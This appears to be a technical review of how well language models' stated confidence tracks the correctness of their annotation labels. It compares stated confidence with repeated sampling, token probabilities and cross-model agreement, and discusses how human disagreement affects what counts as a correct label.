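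Models may also imitate how people express confidence in writing. Xiong and colleagues suspected this when they saw mostly high, round numbers on factual and reasoning questions. People seldom write "I'm 35% sure", so a model has few examples of low numbers to copy. Luna's consistently high confidence on labels fits this explanation better than Opus 5's confidence, which fell on some hard tasks. Imitation may well explain the range of numbers that models prefer, but it can't be all that determines which one they choose.

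Reasoning before answering could make overconfidence worse, because a model that has just written several sentences in favour of "polite" states its confidence with a one-sided argument in its context. The main evidence is that GPT-4 stated 100% confidence on every maths problem in the study by Xiong and colleagues. The comparison of 19 models on labels can't settle the matter, because it didn't run the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Its OpenAI and Gemini models used a low reasoning setting, while Kimi K2.6 had reasoning switched off and was neither among the best nor among the worst calibrated. The linguistic benchmark includes two DeepSeek models, each with and without extended reasoning, which would allow a more direct test on labels.

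Rounding is a poor explanation for large calibration errors. Rounding a confidence to the nearest multiple of five moves it by at most 2.5 percentage points, far less than Luna's median error of 33 points, and the well-calibrated models also used round numbers. In the decision-model evaluation, the language models' confidence was concentrated on a few round values between 0.7 and 0.95. Rounding does cause ties between labels.

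Unclear category definitions are the explanation best supported by evidence from labelling itself. In the empathy task, the models judged whether a reply in a peer-support conversation explored the other person's feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. Each of the 19 language models labelled between 34% and 39% of the replies correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized 91% of the replies that the human annotators had labelled as showing no exploration, but only 4% of those they had labelled as showing strong exploration. It evidently applied a much stricter standard for exploration than the annotators did.

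Ziems and colleagues trained an older, much smaller model on examples of the human labels and reached a macro-F1 of 0.72, while the best of the 19 models reached 0.31. The human labels must therefore follow some pattern that the short description in the prompt didn't convey. A model that consistently applies its own definition is unlikely to state low confidence, even when nearly all of its labels in one category are wrong by the annotators' definition.

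Tichý and colleagues found a milder form of this when models corrected prepositions in the speech of Spanish learners of English. The best model often accepted uses that the annotator had marked as errors, such as "I have been in Belfast". The researchers attribute this partly to the original annotation, which lacked detailed criteria for what counted as an error.

Neither study rewrote the definitions to measure whether confidence improved. The closest test is Denney and DiGiuseppe's comparison of prompts with and without definitions, which gave only weak evidence that definitions help. More detailed definitions are also worth trying because they may prevent some of the errors that confidence doesn't reveal.

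Models also don't seem to lower their confidence when people disagree about a category. For the politeness task, the decision-model evaluation compared six models' confidence on each request with the spread of five annotators' scores. The correlation was never stronger than 0.14, and where it was statistically significant, confidence was slightly higher on requests that divided people more. At least for politeness, this counts against the idea that stated confidence works because models recognize controversial texts.

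### What happens when the wording changes

A team that has tested a prompt may later shorten it, translate it or rename a category. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) argue that confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes but change when the meaning does, and they define three measures for this.

Robustness concerns the prompt. The researchers keep an answer fixed, ask about it with several prompts that mean the same, and calculate the standard deviation (SD) of the confidence values. Averaged over N answers, the score is

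robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σ_i SD(confidence in answer i across prompts)

Suppose two versions of a prompt give confidences of 0.95 and 0.75 for the label "polite". The standard deviation is 0.10, so the robustness for that label is 0.90. Even at that robustness, a team using a threshold of 0.8 would accept the label under the first prompt and check it under the second.

Stability is the same calculation applied to different wordings of an answer, such as "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" for a factual question. Labels have fewer paraphrases, but a similar test would be to replace "impolite" with "rude", or to swap the letters that stand for the categories. Sensitivity, the third measure, compares the change in confidence between answers with different meanings to the change between answers with the same meaning.

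A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why sensitivity matters. They assigned random difficulties to 100,000 imaginary questions and generated ten answers to each, with more wrong answers for harder questions. One rule for assigning confidence was based only on the question's difficulty. It had an expected calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, both very good, but a sensitivity of zero, because it gave the right and wrong answers to a question the same confidence.

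A model might rate how easy a request is to judge and state 0.9 for whichever label it sees. A team can check for this without human labels by asking for the probability that "polite" is correct and then, in a new session, for the probability that "impolite" is correct. With two categories, the answers should add up to about 1. If both are 0.9, the stated confidence depends more on the request than on the label.

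Xia and colleagues tested five ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on nine models and four sets of open-ended factual questions. Methods that did well on calibration or ranking often gave estimates that changed too much when the prompt changed, or too little when the answer changed. Good calibration under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of good calibration under another, at least for factual questions.

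There is more evidence about how a prompt's wording affects labels than about how it affects confidence. In the decision-model evaluation, adding the line that asked for confidence changed a model's accuracy on the pilot tasks by a median of 1.7 points, up or down, and by at most 11.4 points. Tichý and colleagues compared two kinds of long prompt for tagging eighteenth-century letters, one containing a full guide to the tags and the other a set of letters already tagged. Overall accuracy was about the same, but macro-F1 was about 10% better with the tagged letters, which suggests better results on rare tags.

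Changing the model, task or prompt can invalidate the results of an earlier calibration test even if the stated confidence stays the same. For example, if a model stated 90% confidence in a group of labels and 90% of them were correct, a new prompt that lowers accuracy to 80% without changing the stated confidence makes the model overconfident by ten percentage points.

### Training a model to state honest numbers

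Another approach is to train the model to state better numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did this by penalizing a model according to how far its stated confidence was from the outcome. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a number from 0 to 100. At that point, it has a probability q_i of writing each number i. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

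penalty = Σ_i q_i × (y − i/100)²

This penalty is the Brier score described earlier, averaged over all the confidence values the model might have written. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty. This requires knowing whether each answer was correct, but nobody has to decide the right confidence for it in advance.

The square is what makes honesty the best policy. Suppose that a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right with probability η, and that it states a confidence of p. Its average penalty is

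η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals η. If the answers are right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average squared penalty of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would encourage exaggeration, because stating 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 1 would give only 0.30.

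This guarantee describes the best possible result of training, which a real model may not reach. The rule also can't give a model information it lacks, so a model that can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones can do no better than state its average accuracy every time.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multi-step reasoning questions, then tested them on new questions of the same kind and on four other question sets. Average calibration error across the five sets fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral. Ranking also improved, with an AUROC up to 14.4% higher than the best alternative method's. The Brier penalty used by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, didn't improve ranking.

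The improvement varied by question type. Llama's calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on the kind of question it had been trained on, but only from 0.190 to 0.128 on school maths. StrategyQA is probably the most relevant set for labelling, because its yes-or-no questions resemble a task with two categories. Llama's error barely changed on that set, from 0.147 to 0.139, although Ministral's fell from 0.281 to 0.182.

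None of the five sets involves annotation, so it is unknown whether the method would help with politeness or empathy. Applying it directly requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so many commercial models can't be trained this way, though Li, Wu and colleagues also used it to calibrate answers from GPT-4o. Training a model for annotation would require human labels to determine which answers count as correct. The model would then learn to state its chance of agreeing with those annotators, which would depend on where they drew the line between weak and strong empathy.

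## Stated confidence compared with repeated answers and token probabilities

A team can estimate how certain a model is without asking it to state its confidence, by sending the same prompt several times, rewording the prompt, reading the probability of the label's token, or comparing the labels of several models. These methods differ in cost and in the access they require.

| Signal | Calls per text | What the team needs |
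|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1, or 2 with a separate question | The model's text |
| Same prompt sent k times | k | The model's text, at a temperature above 0 |
| k rewordings of the prompt | k | The model's text and k prompts |
| Token probability | 1 | Probabilities from the provider, or an open model |
| Agreement between m models | m, one for each model | Text from m models |

Collecting repeated answers is often affordable. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* measured a cost of $0.12 per 1,000 texts for GPT-5.6 Luna and $1.65 for Claude Sonnet 5, so labelling every text seven times with Luna would cost about half as much as labelling it once with Sonnet 5. Access to token probabilities can be a harder problem than cost. None of the 19 language models in that evaluation returned usable token probabilities through the services the researchers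 used.

### How the alternatives work

Suppose a model labels a request seven times, five times as "polite" and twice as "impolite". The simplest summary is the share of the most common label, 5/7 or 71%. Researchers also use entropy, which measures how mixed the answers are:

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers with label c. For the seven answers,

H = −(5/7 × ln 5/7 + 2/7 × ln 2/7) = 0.240 + 0.358 = 0.598

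Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree. With two categories, its maximum is ln 2, or 0.693, which would require an even split. Seven answers in two categories can produce only four values (0, 0.410, 0.598 and 0.683), and these rank texts in the same order as the share of the most common label. Entropy adds information when there are more categories. The most common label has the same share in a 4–3 split as in a 4–2–1 split, but the entropies are 0.683 and 0.956.

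Repeating a prompt measures only the randomness of sampling, and a few repeats measure it roughly. If "polite" has a token probability of 0.98, there is an 87% chance that seven runs all return it. At 0.90, the chance is still 48%. If the provider supplies token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first, one call gives the same information more precisely.

Rewording the prompt instead tests whether the label depends on how the task is phrased. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning can produce quite different labels, especially in interpretive tasks where the boundaries between categories are unclear. Li and colleagues used seven prompts with GPT-3.5 that varied the format as well as the wording. Some asked for a label, one asked whether a statement was true or false, and another offered lettered options.

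Repeated answers can also come from different models instead of different prompts. *Constructing Reliable Social Networks from Conversational Data* (2025) used the entropy of labels from five language models to choose which utterances people should review first. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels varied much more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider, and that asking a model to imitate individual experts produced little variation.

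### Sharing texts between GPT-3.5 and people

Li and colleagues tested whether these signals help a team divide work between a model and people. For each of their six datasets, they took 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels from GPT-3.5 and the rest from people. They selected the texts for GPT-3.5 to label either at random, by highest stated confidence, or by lowest entropy. They trained the same small classifier on each mixture of labels and measured its macro-F1 on new texts. If a signal helps select texts that GPT-3.5 labels correctly, the classifier trains on fewer wrong labels.

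These are the scores when GPT-3.5 supplied 80% of the labels:

| Task | Random | Stated confidence | Entropy, same prompt | Entropy, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (AG News) | 81.8 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 84.0 |
| Question type (TREC) | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 79.2 |
| Stance on abortion | 50.4 | 52.8 | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Change in word meaning (TempoWiC) | 50.3 | 52.9 | 43.8 | 53.8 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 65.8 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
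| Conversation going wrong | 50.0 | 50.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |

Across all four shares, entropy from reworded prompts did better than stated confidence in 21 of 24 comparisons. Stated confidence did better on question types at 60% (86.5 against 80.8) and on conversations at 20% (70.1 against 66.5) and 60% (64.2 against 62.6). The question-type result may be due to chance, because it is the only comparison in which entropy also did slightly worse than random choice.

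Stated confidence still had some value, beating random choice in 19 of the 24 comparisons and tying in one. It also beat entropy from a single repeated prompt in 18. When the prompt didn't change, GPT-3.5 gave most texts the same label every time, so most of those entropies were 0 and gave little basis for choosing between texts. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain why the reworded prompts did well.

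Part of the advantage of reworded prompts came from better labels, not from a better choice of texts. On the paraphrase task, when GPT-3.5 labelled every text and no choice was involved, the classifier scored 65.9 with labels from the ordinary prompts and 58.6 with labels from the prompts that also requested a confidence. This 7.3-point difference could account for most of the 9.2-point gap at 80%. The word-meaning task is cleaner evidence for entropy, because the prompts that requested a confidence gave a slightly better score when GPT-3.5 labelled everything (43.0 against 42.0), but selecting by entropy still gave the better score at every share.

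Li and colleagues averaged stated confidence over the seven prompts, so it took as many calls as entropy did. They didn't test stated confidence from a single prompt, which might have done worse but would have taken a seventh as many calls.

### An early comparison with token probabilities

In 2024, Farr and colleagues added token probabilities to the comparison. They had GPT-4o and two open models, Flan UL2 and Llama 3.1 8B, label the stance of tweets, the ideology of passages from political books and the framing of news about gun violence. They plotted the errors found against the number of labels checked and scored each signal by the area under this curve. Checking labels in random order would score 50.

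| Signal | GPT-4o | Flan UL2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 63.3 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Stated phrase | 60.2 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Probability of the top label | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| Gap between the top two labels | 65.9 | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| Gaps added across agreeing models | 67.7 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The figures are averages over the three tasks. Stated confidence was almost useless for the two open models. For GPT-4o, it performed nearly as well as the gap and better than the probability of the top label. Combining all three models would rank stated confidence last, but that ranking does not hold for GPT-4o.

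The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two highest label probabilities:

gap = ln P(top label) − ln P(second label)

If "polite" has a probability of 0.72 and "impolite" 0.28, the gap between their log probabilities is 0.94. If the model instead gives half its probability to tokens that aren't labels, such as an opening word of explanation, the two labels get 0.36 and 0.14. The top label's probability has halved, but the gap is still 0.94. This may be why the gap worked better for GPT-4o. Farr and colleagues note that GPT-4o often gave its top token a fairly low probability even on texts that seemed easy by their other measures.

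Token probabilities also need checking against human labels. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), GPT-4o classified Florida voters by their names. Its raw token probabilities were overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for a standard statistical method.

### Five methods on four classification tasks

Merdjanovska and colleagues ran a larger comparison at Amazon with the open model Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models judged whether film-review sentences were positive or negative, rated others on a five-point sentiment scale, sorted questions from Yahoo into ten topics, and judged how relevant products were to shopping searches. The four datasets contain 17,686 texts. The table shows averages for Qwen3-32B, including token use relative to asking for the label alone.

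| Method | Cost | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four stated confidences | 6.8 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 2.3 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Token probability | 1.0 | 0.723 | 0.623 |
| One stated confidence | 1.7 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Agreement between four answers | 4.0 | 0.683 | 0.573 |

Asking for two guesses is the best value here. It came within 0.003 of the most expensive method on the curve and had the highest AUROC, at about a third of the cost. The methods ranked in the same order with Claude, except for token probabilities, which Amazon's service didn't supply. Agreement between answers to one repeated prompt did badly, as it did in the GPT-3.5 experiment. Merdjanovska and colleagues didn't test reworded prompts, which did best in that experiment, so their results don't count against that method.

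The figures in the table come from stepped curves. When the researchers joined the points with straight lines instead, agreement between four answers rose from last place to first, with an area of 0.808. This happened because agreement has at most four levels, so the lines cross wide gaps between them.

Coarse scores also meant that a small gain in accuracy required rejecting many more labels. On the positive-or-negative reviews, more than half of Qwen3-32B's labels had a confidence of exactly 95%. When 23.6% of the labels were rejected, the rest were 97.9% accurate. The next threshold raised accuracy to 98.7% but rejected 39.7% of the labels. A team with a target of 98% would therefore have to send another 140 of the 872 sentences to people.

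When Qwen3-32B reasoned before it answered, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, barely above chance, while that of a single stated confidence stayed at about 0.66. The likely reason for the drop is that the model has usually chosen a label by the end of its reasoning, so the label's token gets a high probability whether the label is right or wrong. Token probability may therefore be less useful relative to stated confidence now that many models reason by default.

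### Scores instead of categories

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) compared the signals on 14 qualities of texts, including formality, politeness and funniness. The models scored each text from 0 to 100 instead of assigning it a category. A score counted as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human score, such as ten points.

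On samples from four of the datasets, agreement between repeated scores also had a higher calibration error than stated confidence for seven of eight models. For GPT-5-mini, the error was 0.654 for agreement and 0.466 for stated confidence. Models often give nearly the same score each time, but that score can still be far from the human one.

Token probability appeared much better calibrated than stated confidence. On the four open models, its calibration error was between 0.180 and 0.228, compared with 0.425 to 0.540 for stated confidence. But Wang and colleagues used the probability of the exact number that the model wrote. A model that writes 72 might almost as easily have written 70 or 75, so that probability can be low even when any of the three would count as correct. These low values may have reduced the calibration error only because the models were often wrong on these tasks. After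 a standard correction based on human scores, all the signals had calibration errors of 0.04 or less, and token probability no longer consistently had the best Brier score.

These results concern calibration and provide little evidence about which signal would rank labels best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether stated confidence is better than token probability, and shows that the result can change with the measurement method even when the answers are the same. Based on the labelling evidence, a recent model's stated confidence is a reasonable first choice for a team that can make only one call, and simply repeating the question is a poor use of further calls.

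### Why a model repeats a wrong label

Repeated answers show how strongly a model favours a label under a given prompt, but not whether the annotators would agree with it. For example, a model that treats every request containing "please" as polite will label a sarcastic request with "please" in it as polite on every run.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often models give consistently wrong answers to hard science questions with four options. Students in a university course collected 50 answers per question from several OpenAI models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tried them, although the students wrote their own prompts,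 so rewording doesn't remove all such errors. These errors would probably be less common on most labelling tasks, because the questions were much harder for the models than sorting news by topic.

Some of that consistency was unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, and both models tested chose option D too rarely regardless of where the correct answer appeared. The sample is small, but the same kind of bias could affect any labelling prompt with lettered categories. If A always means "polite", a bias toward A looks like confidence that the text is polite. Swapping the letters in half of the prompts would reveal this bias.

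Rewording a prompt also doesn't add information missing from the instructions, such as the fact that the politeness raters pictured a co-worker's email. The model can then give the same wrong label for all seven prompts, which results in an entropy of 0.

A second model can catch the first model's systematic errors. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances that experts had also labelled. The majority label was most accurate when all three models agreed and became less accurate as they disagreed more. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead measures how improbable the words of the first model's answer are under a second model, which generates no text. On exam questions, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first model's entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models.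 It requires token probabilities from the second model only, so a team could use an open model to check a commercial one.

Agreement between models is strong evidence that a label is right only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each label 80% of requests correctly as polite or impolite. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the requests, and 94% of those shared labels are right. If they are both wrong on 12% of the requests, they agree on 84%, but only 86% of the shared labels are right. With two categories, models that are both wrong always agree, so comparing their labels can't reveal those errors.

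Models from different companies seem to share mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 science questions that both got wrong. Ding calculated that their separate tendencies would produce a match only 31% of the time. For labels, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models disagree with each other much more on texts that divide human annotators. Comparing models is therefore a good way to find ambiguous texts, but it is less likely to find a clear text that every model misreads because the instructions describe the category badly.

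### Whether combining signals helps

The cheapest combination uses token probabilities to refine the stated number. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the digits it didn't write. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the stated confidence with an average over all the digits:

confidence = Σ_d 10d × P(first digit = d) + Σ_d d × P(second digit = d)

For example, a model might write 95 after assigning probabilities of 0.7 to 9, 0.2 to 8 and 0.1 to 7 for the first digit, and 0.8 to 5 and 0.2 to 0 for the second. The expected value of the first digit is 8.6, which contributes 86, and that of the second is 4, so the refined confidence is 90. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.

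On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630. Reaching 98% accuracy then required rejecting 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, the area under the curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. This was slightly better than averaging four stated confidences, at a quarter of the cost. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more thresholds to choose from, with little improvement in telling right labels from wrong ones.

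A plain average of several stated confidences ignores disagreement between the labels. A team can account for it by averaging the probability of one label instead. If five answers are "polite" at 0.9 and two are "impolite" at 0.8, each "impolite" can count as a 0.2 chance of "polite", which gives an average of 0.70 instead of 0.87. Neither Li and colleagues nor Merdjanovska and colleagues tested this method.

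Farr and colleagues got a larger gain from combining models. For each label, they added up the gaps of all the models that chose it, so a label scored highly if several models chose it with large gaps. This was the best of their five signals in six of nine combinations of model and task. On the political books, however, each model's own gap worked better for both open models (60.3 against 54.3 for Flan UL2, and 62.7 against 58.4 for Llama). Adding other models' signals can make a ranking worse if those models are unreliable on the task.

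Ding combined the measures differently, ranking GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 science questions by repeat agreement, stated confidence and a token probability, then averaging the three ranks. The combined score ranked answers no better than repeat agreement alone (its correlation with correctness was 0.30, against 0.31). Its calibration error was much lower, at 0.13 against 0.30, but average ranks centre on 0.5 by construction, which is close to the model's accuracy on such questions. On a task with 90% accuracy, the scores would still centre on 0.5 and be far too low until someone corrected them with human labels.

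## What counts as a correct label when people disagree

The argument for accepting confident labels assumes that a label is good if it matches the reference label. But the annotators who produced the reference label often disagreed about the text. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness. When it reflects more than one defensible reading, researchers call it human label variation. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) credits Plank with formalizing this idea in 2022. Earlier work mostly treated disagreement as noise.

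A team can score a model's labels against the majority vote of several crowd workers, a trained expert's label, or the full distribution of human votes. The same model can look well calibrated by one standard and badly calibrated by another.

### The same labels under different standards

Suppose five annotators label each of 100 sentences as polite or impolite and always split three to two. A model picks the majority's label every time and states a confidence of 0.6.

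| Standard | Labels that match | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The majority of the five | 100% | 0.40 |
| One of the five, chosen at random | 60% | 0 |
| An expert who sides with the majority on 70 sentences | 70% | 0.10 |

The model looks badly underconfident when compared with the majority label, but it is perfectly calibrated when compared with a randomly chosen annotator, which amounts to using the distribution of votes. The expert's figure is made up and could be almost any value.

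A very different situation can produce the same confidence. Suppose the annotators are unanimous on all 100 sentences, and the model gets 60 of them right with a confidence of 0.6. Now it is calibrated against both the majority and a random annotator. With two categories, let r be the chance that the model's label is the majority label, and m the share of annotators in the majority. The chance of matching a random annotator is

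P(match) = r × m + (1 − r) × (1 − m)

In the first case r is 1 and m is 0.6, and in the second r is 0.6 and m is 1, so both give 0.6. A single number therefore can't show whether the model predicts a split among people or is uncertain about what they think.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem on a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences relates, for example whether one follows from the other. They considered a hypothetical perfect classifier that gives each category a probability equal to its share of the human votes. Measured against the majority label, its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. Because the perfect classifier's top label always matches the majority, that 0.25 is the average share of people who chose a different label.

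They proposed measuring the distance between the probabilities and the votes on each text as half the sum of the absolute differences. A model that gives "polite" 0.9 when 60% of people chose it is off by 0.3. A standard correction cut the ordinary classifier's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The dataset's creators had picked sentence pairs that divided earlier annotators, so the two standards would conflict less on most tasks. The classifiers' probabilities were internal rather than stated, but the distance is calculated the same way for stated confidence.

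Votes are an imperfect standard too, especially when there are few of them. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a sentence polite, a new panel of five will have a majority for "polite" only 68% of the time. The hate speech comments in *Beyond Hard Labels* had one to five votes each, and the vote was tied on 379 of the 3,000 comments. *Beyond Hard Labels* chose the reference labels for those comments at random, so a model will match at most half of them on average. This alone lowers the highest accuracy a model can be expected to reach by about six points.

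The majority's share of the vote can also be a poor estimate of the chance that the majority is right. If each annotator is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of a hundred annotators will almost always be right, even though only about 70 of them choose the correct label. Singer and colleagues found this kind of underconfidence across 39 crowdsourcing datasets. In one dataset, with ten judgments for each of 800 sentence pairs, the vote share had a calibration error of 0.169. This matters for tasks with a definite answer that individual workers sometimes miss, but questions of taste may have no correct answer.

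### Crowds, experts and models

In early comparisons between models and people, researchers took a human standard for granted. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found in 2023 that ChatGPT agreed with human reference labels more often than crowd workers did. Törnberg later reported that language models did better than expert coders on political social media messages. Those results concern the labels, so they don't show whether a model's confidence would have indicated which labels to trust.

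*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* drops the assumption that the human label is correct. It repeats tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts and two categories each. The three authors, all doctoral students in political science, labelled the texts without discussing them, and 13 models followed the same instructions. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of annotators:

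α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The coders agreed much more on some categories than on others. On negative campaigning, alpha was 0.87 and two coders gave the same label 98.7% of the time. On emotive rhetoric, alpha was −0.02 and two coders agreed 53.3% of the time. That means all three agreed on only about 30 of the 100 texts, so a reference label for emotive rhetoric would depend heavily on who supplied it.

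The models also agreed with people more on the tasks where people agreed more with each other. On the seven tasks with more reliable human labels, the coders' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the coders' alpha was 0.28 and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A group of 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task, agreed with the coders less than the models did.

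For two of the tasks, the researchers also recruited five specialists with doctorates to label the ten texts per task on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

| Pair of annotators | Same label, models agreed | Same label, models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Specialist and student coder | 90% | 56% |
| Specialist and model | 90% | 56% |
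| Specialist and crowd worker | 68% | 66% |
| Model and crowd worker | 68% | 57% |

The study did not examine stated confidence, but these figures show how much the choice of standard could matter for it. If a model had stated 0.9 for every text in the first column, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated against a specialist and overconfident by 22 points against a crowd worker. Using the majority label of several crowd workers helps, but the model would still look overconfident. If five workers each had a 68% chance of being right and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 81% of the time.

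The second column limits how confident a model can reasonably be. If a share m of specialists prefers one of two labels, two randomly chosen specialists agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Agreement of 60% corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28, so even the best possible labels would match a randomly chosen specialist only about 72% of the time. By that standard, a model that states 0.9 confidence on such texts is overconfident. The percentages are rough because each column covers only 20 texts.

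The study concludes that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence when a model disagrees with them, but there are reasons to be cautious about this. The coders had no training on the tasks and never reconciled their differences. A practised team would probably agree more, which would make the models look worse by comparison. The researchers also drafted the instructions with the help of GPT-5.5, so the wording may suit models. Agreement shows only that annotators read texts alike, and they could all be missing the concept that the original researchers had in mind. The researchers did compare their labels with the original ones for three of the studies, and found no sign that their annotators disagreed with the original annotators more than with each other.

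Human agreement also matters for judging earlier results. Gligorić and colleagues got a kappa of 0.57 for GPT-4o on stance towards global warming. Agreement between the annotators ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 across rounds, so GPT-4o may have been close to the limit set by human agreement. Its kappa of 0.43 on political leaning is harder to interpret because no agreement figures exist for that dataset. Its low-confidence errors there could be misreadings or disputed cases.

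Using experts doesn't remove the difficulty. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) compared labels of evaluative language from models and non-expert annotators with those of one senior linguist. The models beat the non-experts on some categories, but neither group did better than moderately well across all of them. With only one expert, we can't tell how many of the differences from that expert's labels another linguist would have shared.

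### Whether stated probabilities follow the votes

If we read stated confidence as a report of human opinion, it should rise and fall with the votes. On the news sentences in *Beyond Hard Labels*, it generally did for "factual" and "writer opinion", but not for "mixed".

The table compares the votes with each model's bare label and with its full probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is closer.

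| Model | News, label only | News, probabilities | Hate speech, label only | Hate speech, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.294 | 0.157 | 0.293 | 0.268 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.259 | 0.130 | 0.232 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.303 | 0.162 | 0.332 | 0.280 |

The probabilities were closer to the votes in all six comparisons, by about half on the news sentences and by much less on hate speech. The smaller improvement on hate speech is probably due in part to how few votes the comments had. A comment with two votes can only have vote shares of 0, 50 or 100%, which no sensible set of probabilities would reproduce exactly.

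Luna's overconfidence better explains its small improvement. Luna gave one category a probability of at least 0.9 on 94% of the hate speech comments, or all but about 180. Since 379 comments had tied votes, it must have done so on at least 170 of those. Sonnet 5 gave a probability of 0.95 or higher on only 6% of comments, compared with 88% for Luna.

The researchers then looked at all the probabilities for a text, not just the highest. The experts agreed more with each other on news sentences where Luna and Sonnet 5 concentrated their probability on one category. The pattern was weaker and less regular for Qwen3-32B. On hate speech, it was inconsistent at intermediate levels of concentration, although people agreed most on the comments where each model's probabilities were most concentrated.

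More direct evidence comes from educational assessment, where *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared the stated confidence of three small models on scoring decisions where the human raters were unanimous and where they split. Claude Haiku averaged 0.909 on unanimous decisions and 0.833 on split ones. GPT Nano went from 0.824 to 0.769, and Gemini Lite from 0.994 to 0.980. If confidence were normally distributed, Haiku's gap would mean that a random unanimous decision had higher confidence than a random split one about 79% of the time. That is a fairly strong signal of disagreement, but Haiku's average on split decisions was still above 0.8, so a team that accepted every label above 0.8 would accept many of them.

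This contrasts with the six models whose confidence barely followed the spread of the politeness ratings. The models and tasks both differ, so it's hard to say why. Raters who score student work usually have a rubric, and a model given the same rubric might be able to identify answers that fall between two descriptions. The politeness prompt didn't describe a borderline case.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) found that a model judging pairs of answers could be as accurate as a single human annotator and still overestimate how often it agreed with the majority. To better match the annotators' votes, the study showed the model a few examples, perhaps three, of one annotator's past choices and asked for a judgment, then repeated this with examples from other annotators and combined the results. This halved the calibration error compared with token probability and stated confidence. The method requires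 records of individual annotators' choices, which many datasets don't keep. It also works only if the examples change the model's answers, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* found little variation when models imitated individual experts.

### How well people know when they are right

Holding a model's confidence to a higher standard than an annotator's would be unfair, because people's confidence has some of the same defects. Only a few studies compare the two on tasks similar to labelling.

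*Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Five people and the open model Llama 3.1 70B predicted yes-or-no features, such as a point of grammar, for 180 language entries, using the same evidence about related and neighbouring languages. The correct answers came from a linguistic database.

| Confidence | People: share of answers | People: accuracy | Llama: share of answers | Llama: accuracy |
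|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13% | 79% | 16% | 64% |
| Medium | 26% | 96% | 44% | 96% |
| High | 61% | 99.7% | 41% | 100% |

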